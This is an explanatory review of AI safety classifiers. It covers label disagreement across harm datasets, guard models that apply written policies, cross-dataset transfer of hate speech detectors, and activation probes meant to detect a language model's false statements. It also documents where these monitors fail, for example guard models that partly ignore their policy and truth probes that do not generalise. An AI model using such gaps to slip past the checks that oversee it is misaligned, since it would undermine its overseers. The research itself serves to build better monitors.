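The two versions contain the same texts and the same human judgments, but 13.2% of their labels differ. Ghosh and colleagues used the permissive version for all their experiments. A detector trained on one version will look worse when tested on the other.

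### How large is the mismatch?

In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini relabel 119,561 image-generator prompts from eight datasets using AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from government regulations and company policies. GPT-4o mini assigned many prompts originally labelled as criminal activity to economic harm, and most of those originally labelled as discrimination or bias to sexual content. The new and original labels agreed more often for sexual content, self-harm and hate.

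Errors in the relabelling may explain some of this mismatch. When the researchers checked 1,316 of the new labels by hand, they estimated that GPT-4o mini was right 96% of the time when it chose sexual content but only 56% of the time when it chose economic harm. The 56% estimate is based on 30 prompts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. The shift from discrimination to sexual content therefore looks like a real difference in labelling, but the shift from crime to economic harm could be partly due to GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

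Disagreement over which kind of harm a prompt involves matters little to a detector that only separates safe from unsafe, though it could ruin a test of a specialized crime detector. But Bavalatti and colleagues also found disagreement about whether prompts were harmful at all. Their method classed about a quarter of the prompts as benign, even though every prompt had a harm label in its original dataset. One reason is that researchers had written some innocent-looking prompts to make an image generator produce something harmful, and Bavalatti and colleagues classed these as benign because they judged prompts by their wording.

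Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, measured how well guard models detect violations of different industries' rules. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies, including social media rules and the EU AI Act. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and similar examples that complied. The researchers then tested 19 guard models on these examples. The table shows some of the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

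| Guard model | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.0 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 25.9 | 76.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.3 | 51.9 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 85.6 |

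Half of the examples are violations, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 66.7. Granite Guardian, the best guard model on the EU AI Act, scored only 67.9.

Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity but caught 3.8% of the violations of the EU AI Act. Many practices that the Act restricts, such as subliminal manipulation, differ greatly from what most content moderation systems look for. But Llama Guard 3 caught 38.7% of the same violations, so a missing category may not fully explain the low score. Results on Instagram's rules fit better with the idea that datasets define harm differently. The 19 models averaged 0.715 on hate speech, which nearly every taxonomy includes, and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation, which neither Aegis 2.0 nor OpenAI's dataset lists by name.

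The last two rows show two older Aegis models, one defensive and one permissive, which appear to differ mainly in how their developers treated the Needs Caution label. The defensive model had the higher F1 score on all 12 sets of rules that Kang and colleagues report. On finance, its recall was 60.9%, against 32.0% for the permissive model.

### The lowest error a single classifier can reach

Disagreement between datasets puts a floor under the error of any single classifier. Suppose two datasets contain the same inputs and count equally, but give different labels to a share *d* of those inputs. On each disputed input, a classifier that sees only the input has to give one answer, which will be right for one dataset and wrong for the other. Its error on those inputs is therefore one half on average. Even if it makes no mistakes elsewhere,

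average error ≥ *d* / 2.

If two datasets label the same 10,000 prompts and disagree on 12% of them (*d* = 12%), any single classifier gets at least 1,200 of the 20,000 labels wrong, or 6%. Its answer on each of the 1,200 disputed prompts must contradict one of the datasets, so guessing at random on those prompts doesn't help. Two classifiers, one per dataset, could each make zero errors. For the two versions of the Aegis 2.0 labels, *d* is 13.2%, so a single classifier's minimum error rate is 6.6%.

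An average error of 6% can be unevenly split between the datasets. A classifier that follows the first dataset's definition exactly will have 0% error on that dataset and 12% on the second. If the first dataset supplies 90% of the training data, this is also the best strategy, since the average error is only 1.2%, but the classifier still gets every disputed case in the smaller dataset wrong.

A pooled classifier can get below the error floor only by recognizing which dataset an input comes from. This is impossible if the inputs are the same, but Fomin found that real datasets are easy to tell apart. The shortcut would lower the error on both test sets, but the deployed detector would then apply a definition of harmful based on how the text looks instead of the product's rules.

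*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which nearly every input is disputed. It pairs 265 images with different written policies, and for 262 of them the correct answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others. For example, a medical policy may permit nudity that a family policy forbids. Six specialized image guard models had average accuracies between 47% and 53%, which is about what the formula predicts for a classifier that ignores the policy when *d* is close to 100%.

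On existing text datasets, the penalty for using a single detector is much smaller. In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one detector for each of five datasets, including Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and then a single detector for all five. With a three-billion-parameter model, the specialists' average F1 on unsafe responses was 0.887 and the joint detector's was 0.880. The joint detector was slightly better on WildGuardMix and slightly worse on the other four. Either the datasets disagree on few of the inputs they contain, or the joint detector has learned to recognize which dataset an input comes from. The result can't show which explanation is right, because the joint detector was trained on every dataset in the test.

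The floor also matters only when a detector has to satisfy both definitions. A company with one content policy can choose its own definition and correct its training labels to match. It gains nothing from maintaining a second detector for someone else's definition. A company that runs both a game and a business assistant may need two definitions, which would require either two detectors or one that is given the applicable rules.

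### Relabelling the data or keeping categories separate

Relabelling everything under one taxonomy removes the conflict if the new labels are good. Bavalatti and colleagues ended up with 6.6% of their prompts in a catch-all category for other harms, and their labelling model was less than 80% accurate on nearly all the rarer categories. Many prompts belonged in several categories, so assigning each to only one made some errors unavoidable.

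Ghosh and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. They needed labels for the assistant's responses, but their annotators had labelled whole conversations. When they copied each conversation's label onto the response, their guard model had an F1 of 0.51 on responses in WildGuardTest and 0.52 on XSTest, another safety benchmark. When three language models voted on new labels instead, the scores rose to at least 0.75 and 0.79. However, the researchers had chosen those three models partly because their labels agreed with WildGuard's. Both benchmarks have ties to WildGuard, so some of the gain may come from adopting the test sets' definition of harm.

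Another approach is to keep a separate label for each category and let companies choose which ones to block in each product. A company that doesn't mind swearing, for example, can allow profanity. This works only if the detector can tell the categories apart. Bei and colleagues measured this with mean average precision, which is high when a detector ranks the correct categories above the others. Their detector averaged 0.86 over the five datasets, compared with 0.59 for the best prompted model they tried.

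Finer categories may also help with the safe/unsafe decision. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard model with instructions that listed only the core categories, and another with instructions that added the finer ones. With the same safe/unsafe labels, average F1 was 0.787 for the core list and 0.803 for the longer list. The advantage disappeared when they added examples of refusals to the training data (0.813 for the core list and 0.808 for the longer one), so the effect is small at best.

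Switching categories on and off cannot resolve disagreements within a category. Hate speech datasets, for instance, define hate differently, and a single switch would turn all those definitions on or off together. It also cannot add a category that nobody labelled. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) makes this point about AIR-Bench, a benchmark whose users can choose from 314 predefined risks but can't add new ones.

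### Guard models that read the policy

The third remedy is to give the detector each dataset's definition of "harmful" along with the input. In principle, this is a legitimate way to remove the error floor. If two datasets label the same prompt differently but each supplies its own policy, the detector receives two different inputs and can answer both correctly.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a written policy and some content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

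OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on applying several policies to the same text, and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all the policies were right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI made it from and 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right 47% of the time.

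Detectors work fairly well on a new policy when it resembles the ones in their training data. Ghosh and colleagues gave their guard model definitions of four new categories. Its F1 scores were 0.72 on financial advice, 0.88 on legal advice, 0.90 on medical advice and 0.70 on requests for explicit images. All four scores rose by 1.5 to 7.3 points when they added training data about keeping a chatbot on topic, a task that has little to do with safety but requires close attention to written instructions. Bei and colleagues added the Aegis 2.0 policies to a detector that had never trained on Aegis labels, and it detected violations 92% as well as one trained on those labels. It was much worse at naming which Aegis policy a response had violated until it was given about 50 examples of each.

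Longer policies with interacting rules are much harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* asks a model to list every rule that a conversation breaks. At the first level, each policy has about 16 separate rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third rewrites the policy in terms of an invented framework, so the model can't rely on familiar ideas about safety. The table shows how often a model listed exactly the right rules.

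| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the second level from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply most rules but could not keep track of a whole policy. However, this method requires a separate call for every rule, and it barely helped with the invented frameworks. The test is harder than ordinary moderation, because real policies don't use fictional concepts and some teams only need to know whether a conversation breaks any rule. Still, it shows that giving a model a policy doesn't ensure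 that the model will follow it.

Some guard models partly ignore the policy they receive. *LPG* (2026) tests this by taking conversations that break a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. It seems to have learned what violations usually look like, and it often still flags them after the rule is deleted.

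Training on more policies helps most with the policies in the training data. When Pham and colleagues added policies from one benchmark to their guard model's training, its score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two others improved only slightly. Song and colleagues tried to teach their model to follow the stated policy by training it on pairs in which the image stays the same and a change of policy reverses the answer. The seven-billion-parameter model was right 86.3% of the time on familiar kinds of policy and 69.9% on held-out kinds. The base model scored 50.7% on the held-out kinds, so the training partly carried over.

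Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model with no such training, scored 78.3% on the held-out policies. The specialized model still scored higher on a measure that gives credit only for handling both sides of a policy change correctly (70.4 versus 55.9). It was also about 36 times as fast, which matters for a service that checks every image.

A team with one stable policy and plenty of labels may not need a model that reads policies. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is such a model. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to send to its internal policy-reading model.

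## How well do content moderation classifiers carry over to other datasets?

Hate speech research has the longest record of testing classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. Hate speech is language that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of their identity, such as their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Researchers have built dozens of hate speech datasets, mostly from social media, and since 2018 several groups have trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. The early classifiers usually did much worse on the new data. Performance drops less for some classifiers built on larger language models, but a classifier trained on the target dataset still usually does best.

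### How much the early classifiers lost

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compared eight early studies, seven of which tested classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. The classifiers ranged from simple models that count short strings of letters to BERT, a small pretrained language model that researchers fine-tune for a particular task. The studies mostly report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. If 10% of posts are hateful, a classifier that calls every post harmless is 90% accurate but has a macro F1 of only about 47 out of 100.

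Swamy and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on each of four datasets and found that its scores dropped by 2 to 30 points when they tested it on the others. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) tested two older kinds of neural network, and both lost more than 30 points when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another.

In *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, Hong and Gauch (2023) trained BERT on each of six datasets and tested each resulting model on all six. They balanced each dataset so that half of its posts were hateful or abusive. The scores below are F1 for the hateful or abusive class.

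| Training dataset | Own test set | Average on other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Founta (Twitter) | 0.922 | 0.669 |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 0.692 | 0.665 |
| Offensive Reddit | 0.931 | 0.617 |
| Razavi (Usenet and others) | 0.866 | 0.718 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 0.896 | 0.555 |

A classifier that flagged everything would score 0.667 on these test sets, and three of the six averages on other platforms are below that. The classifier trained on Razavi, which has fewer than 1,000 posts, transferred best. The one trained on Offensive Reddit scored highest on its own test set but second-lowest on other platforms. Offensive Reddit's abusive posts come from one collection and its harmless posts from another, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart instead of recognizing abuse. Hong and Gauch also trained BERT to recognize emotions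 alongside abuse, which raised the averages on other platforms by 0.03 to 0.06 at best.

### Keywords, prolific authors and definitions

Yin and Zubiaga cite estimates that offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so a random sample would contain very few. Researchers therefore search for slurs and other keywords, or collect posts from known offenders, which skews the topics in their datasets. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found "football" and "announcer" among the words most strongly associated with hate in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so a classifier trained on it could flag harmless posts about sports. Classifiers also often wrongly flag posts that contain neutral words for targeted groups, such as "gay" and "woman".

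Wiegand and colleagues also found that classifiers transferred well among three datasets, Founta, Kaggle and Razavi. Classifiers trained on one of them had F1 scores above 70 on the others, compared with about 60 or less when the training or test set came from outside the group. They attributed this to less biased sampling and a larger share of explicit abuse. The same three datasets have the highest averages in Hong and Gauch's matrix.

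A few prolific authors can distort a dataset too. Two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem dataset, and their tweets appear in both the training and test data. Arango and colleagues (2020) showed that two classifiers then considered state of the art had overfitted to these users' writing styles. Both lost around 30 points of macro F1 on another dataset. Mistakes in the original evaluations had also inflated the classifiers' scores. In one case, the developers duplicated examples before splitting the data, which can put copies of the same tweet in both sets.

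Datasets also use the same label for different things, as safety datasets do with "unsafe". Fortuna and colleagues (2020) compared classes by averaging each one's word embeddings, which are vectors that capture how words are used. They found that "hate speech" in a dataset by Davidson and colleagues was very different from the hate classes in the Waseem data, but relatively close to Kaggle's "identity hate". The annotation guidelines may explain the difference, since Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it used a sexist or racial slur, while Davidson and colleagues told annotators that an offensive word wasn't enough. According to Hong and Gauch's summary, Fortuna and colleagues (2021) later traced poor transfer to different proportions of explicit and implicit hate, and recommended precise categories such as sexism or racism.

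Defining categories precisely may not be enough for a classifier to carry over to other datasets. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained a classifier on CMS, a dataset about sexism. It scored 87 on CMS but 52 on AYR, whose hateful tweets are also mostly sexist.

### Training on thirteen datasets at once

Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested whether combining datasets produces a more robust classifier. They took 13 datasets, kept only English tweets, removed near duplicates and reduced the labels to hate or not hate. This left 83,230 tweets, 33% of them hateful. They fine-tuned four small language models: BERT, RoBERTa, and two that specialize in tweets, BERTweet and TimeLMs. As a baseline, they used a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier.

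Each model was trained on single datasets, on all of them together, and on a mix of all of them the same size as the best single dataset. The best single dataset depended on the model. Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) transferred best for BERTweet and the SVM; AYR (only 1,147 training tweets) for TimeLMs and RoBERTa; and HTPO, a collection of tweets about the 2020 US election, for BERT. The table shows macro F1 averaged over 12 test sets, leaving out the thirteenth dataset because it has no harmless tweets.

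| Model | Best single dataset | Mix of the same size | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.3 (MHS) | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 (AYR) | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (AYR) | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 57.2 (HTPO) | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| SVM | 47.7 (MHS) | 62.2 | 61.2 |

(The paper prints 67.2 for the SVM's mix, but its twelve scores average 62.2.)

Every model did better when trained on the mix than on the best single dataset, which Antypas and Camacho-Collados take as evidence that diverse data helps even when the amount of data doesn't increase. But unlike the single datasets, the mix had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, which may also have helped.

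Much of the advantage also comes from one test set, DEAP, which covers prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 97% of its tweets are hateful. The language models trained on a single dataset scored between 10 and 20 on it, while those trained on the mix scored between 49 and 54. Flagging every tweet would score 49. Without DEAP, the mix leads by 7.5 points for BERTweet and 1.9 for BERT, and has no advantage for TimeLMs or RoBERTa. The full pool still leads the best single dataset by 5 to 9 points for all four language models.

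Models trained on the full pool usually scored only slightly lower on a dataset's own test set than models trained on that dataset alone. BERTweet scored 89.3 on MHS after training on MHS alone and 87.7 after training on everything. On AYR, TimeLMs lost half a point and RoBERTa gained 0.7. The drop was larger for BERTweet on CMS, at about 5 points, and for BERT on HTPO, which fell 13 points from 73.5 to 60.5. HTPO labels hatred of political opponents, which other datasets may not count as hate speech. Training on the small mix lowered scores more, by 5 to 17 points on MHS, AYR and HTPO, partly because it contained few tweets from each dataset.

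The pooled classifiers trained on part of every dataset they were tested on, so these results don't measure how well they transfer. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected one independent test set, on which training on the full pool beat training on the best single dataset by at most 4.4 points. The small mix did better than the full pool with all four language models (78.3 against 56.2 for RoBERTa). But this test set has only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, and one person labelled it, so both results are weak evidence.

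Pooling datasets also helped the classifier identify the group under attack. When TimeLMs was trained only on the HateX dataset, its F1 on hatred of disabled people was 0. Training on all the datasets raised it to 74.2. However, 1,387 of the 1,438 tweets in that category come from one dataset, so the model may partly have learned to recognize tweets from that dataset.

### Have larger language models closed the gap?

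Small models still transfer badly. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive tweets. The model's macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of another dataset, MLMA. Poor transfer explains at most part of that drop, because adding MLMA posts to the training data raised the MLMA score only to between 0.51 and 0.54. Ren and colleagues counted 88% of the English MLMA posts as offensive, which leaves few harmless examples to learn from.

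Adding the MLMA data lowered scores on OLID by 3 to 4 points. When Ren and colleagues instead continued training on 500 MLMA posts in one language, without any OLID data, scores on OLID fell by 14 to 36 points. A team that adapts a detector to a new dataset should therefore keep some of the old data in training.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles et al., 2026) compared BERT-style classifiers with fine-tuned language models of up to 27 billion parameters. It trained them on three datasets (MHS, HateXplain and Stormfront) and tested every classifier on all three. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three test sets.

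| Model | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on another dataset | Prompted, no training | Checklist, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The two Gemma models' scores drop about half as much as BERT's when the training data comes from another dataset. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the smaller Gemma does as well as the larger one and Mistral's scores drop as much as BERT's. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), however, found that larger models transferred better. It also found that training only a linear classifier on top of a large model, instead of fine-tuning the whole model, lowered scores by less than 2 points on the model's own dataset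 but by up to 7 on others.

Asking a model directly whether a post was hate speech worked about as well as applying BERT to a new dataset. The checklist in the last column did much better. Girón and colleagues had the model answer ten narrower questions, such as whether the post dehumanizes a group or whether the speaker endorses the hateful words or is only quoting them. They then trained a small decision tree to turn the answers into a verdict. The tree can learn how the answers relate to one dataset's labels, but its input doesn't include the wording of the posts, so it can't learn which topics or authors to flag. The main drawback is that every post requires ten calls to the model.

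The most direct comparison of specialized classifiers with a general one is *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), in which Edman, Dementieva and Fraser fine-tuned a single four-billion-parameter model, HIPPO, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. HIPPO receives a question in each dataset's own terms, such as whether a text is hateful or which category of sexism it belongs to, whereas Antypas and Camacho-Collados had reduced everything to hate or not hate. Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine datasets, then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on those nine.

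| Detector | All 17 tasks | Five main yes/no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT5-mini, prompted | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| HIPPO, test dataset left out | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| One model per dataset | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| HIPPO, all datasets | 70.3 | 78.2 |

HIPPO beat the specialists on 14 of the 17 tasks, so combining the datasets didn't lower performance on average. But its average score fell by 14 points when the test dataset was left out of training, which put it well below the specialists.

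Most of that loss comes from tasks that depend on a dataset's own categories. The second column averages the five tasks that only involve deciding whether a post is, for example, hateful, sexist or offensive, where the loss is 5 points. On a more detailed task from HatEval, which includes deciding whether hate has a specific target, the score fell from 80.0 to 29.3. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ in how they define or collect targeted hate. About half of the training examples in HatEval are targeted, compared with 85% or more in two other datasets with the same task.

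GPT5-mini trails the specialists by an average of 2.4 points on the five yes/no tasks. The gap is that small only because GPT5-mini did much better on HatEval (66.8 against 55.7); on the other four tasks, it trails by about 6 points. GPT5-mini is a weak representative of general monitors because it is a small model and its prompts contained no definitions. A frontier model given each dataset's guidelines might do better.

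Better training data may also help. *PersonaHate* (2026) generated synthetic hate speech and trained classifiers on it. The best classifiers had F1 scores above 70% on three of four outside benchmarks, even though the benchmarks label hate differently.

### A day of real tweets

Benchmarks contain far more hate speech than real traffic does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022 and labeled by trained native speakers. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The study tested three kinds of system on these tweets: popular open-source classifiers, the commercial service Perspective API, and GPT-5.1 with a prompt that defined hate speech. It didn't train any of them on the tweets, so the results don't show how well a classifier trained on them would do.

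Perspective API ranked tweets best in all eight languages, but its average precision was only 0.11 in English and ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 also reached high recall only at very low precision. The most common false alarms were rude or profane tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Human annotators also found this boundary hard, and agreed with each other only moderately.

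The rankings were still useful for deciding what people should review. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator reading only those high-scoring tweets would find a hateful one about every 22 tweets, compared with every 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators starting with tweets that had both high scores and high early engagement, and estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets this way would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

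## Is there one signal for truth inside a language model, or many?

Text classifiers rely on a post's wording, which varies between datasets. A probe uses a model's activations instead, which may vary less. If the activations for true and false statements differed in the same way on every subject, a probe trained on sentences about cities might also detect a lie about a company's accounts. One truth probe could then replace a collection of specialized ones. Researchers have found evidence for and against a common signal, partly because they tested for it in different ways.

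### What a truth direction is

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short templated statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They ran each statement through a Llama-2 model and recorded the activation vector at the closing full stop. They chose this position after an experiment in which the model had to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements at the end of the statement were among those that pushed the model toward answering "TRUE", so the activations there affect its answer.

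The simplest probe in the paper takes the average activation vector of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

Researchers call θ a truth direction. The probe uses θ as its weights, so a statement's score rises as its activations move along θ and stays the same when they move at right angles to it. Logistic regression, a more common method, looks for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. It may tilt that direction to cancel out another feature that varies in the training data, which may not help on new data.

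To use the probe as a lie detector, a team records activations while the model gives its own answers and flags the answers with low truth scores. One probe can cover all subjects if they share a truth direction, but the team needs a separate probe for each subject if each has its own.

### Why the word "not" confused early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested earlier truth probes on negated statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probes' accuracy fell by roughly 20%. This looked like good evidence that the probes had learned something other than truth.

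Marks and Tegmark suggest what that might be. In ordinary sentences about cities, truth goes together with close association: Paris and France belong together, and Paris and Australia don't. Negation reverses this relationship. Suppose the activations have just two components. The first, *t*, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second, *a*, is +2 when the sentence names a city and its own country, and −2 otherwise. The difference between the averages then gives these scores, up to a constant factor:

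| Statement | *t* | *a* | Trained without negations (*t* + 2*a*) | Trained with negations (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

The probe trained without negations has an AUROC of 1 on ordinary sentences and 0 on negated ones. A general truth direction exists in this example, but the first training set did not favor it over other directions. Adding negated sentences to the training set cancels out the association component and leaves the truth component.

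Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a similar structure in real models in *Truth is Universal*. They describe a two-dimensional subspace with one direction that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, and another along which true and false swap sides when a statement is negated. A classifier that uses both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements.

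How well a probe handles negation also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The bar for "worked" was low, an AUROC above 0.5, but the pattern suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's result had as much to do with the models of the time as with the probes.

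How well a truth probe generalises also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on city statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but those from the middle layers transferred well. The paper also measures how much of the truth-related variation in activations each of Bürger's two directions explains. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

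For simple facts, the evidence for a common truth direction is good. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares one of Marks and Tegmark's probe results with a classifier that sees only the words. The probes and the classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations, then judged negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The classifier was right 50% of the time, which is chance, while the probes on two Llama-2 models were right 96% and 99% of the time. The probes can't simply have measured how likely the text was, because the probability that Llama-2-70B gives a statement in this vocabulary dataset has a correlation of −0.89 with its truth. A probe for likely text would have got most answers wrong.

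### From simple facts to other tasks

Statements about cities are much more alike than the things people ask an assistant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, summaries and other texts. They trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the other eight, which come from three kinds of task absent from the training data. The results below are for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B-chat, and chance is 50%.

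| Detector | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA alone | 54.4% |
| The model itself, asked whether the text is correct | 64.8% |
| Probe trained on 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% |
| Probe trained on all the datasets, including these eight | 79.1% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples. Adding other datasets to the training data closed more than half of the gap between that probe and one trained on the test datasets. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

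The probe's design makes it harder to say that it found one truth direction. For each training dataset, Liu and colleagues picked the attention heads (parts of the model that carry information between tokens) that best predicted that dataset's labels. They then combined the outputs of all the selected heads into one input for the probe, so it could rely on different heads for different datasets. But the probe did better than chance on unfamiliar tasks, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to a training dataset.

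*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-dataset-out test on a smaller collection of datasets. The table shows the average AUROC on three question-answering and fact-checking datasets for probes trained only on TruthfulQA and for probes trained on several datasets, excluding the one being tested.

| Model | TruthfulQA alone | Several datasets, tested one left out |
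|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

These gains are large, but the averages leave out HaluEval, the dataset on which transfer was worst. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues excluded it because its examples combine a question, a passage and an answer, a different structure from TruthfulQA's. A general monitor would have to work despite such differences.

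Azizian and colleagues came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They used seven datasets: three of general knowledge questions, two of mathematics problems, one of biology questions, and TriviaQA, which they describe as reading comprehension. The model, usually Qwen 2.5 7B, answered every question, and another language model marked the answers. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts, but badly between most other pairs. Probes trained on six datasets also scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

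To explain this, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. That description is loose, because a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A further test is more convincing. They used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the six other probes, and it still performed worse than a probe trained directly on that dataset, so the other six did not capture all of the useful signal.

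The experiments also measured different things. Liu and Cho gave the model correct and incorrect answers to read, while Azizian's probes had to predict whether the model's own answer was right. A model that makes an honest mistake in a mathematics problem may contain no sign that the answer is false. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer gets worse as statements take more steps to check. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city version had 0.82. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. True and false statements were barely separable in the activations for these harder tasks, so the lack of a shared direction explains only part of the poor transfer.

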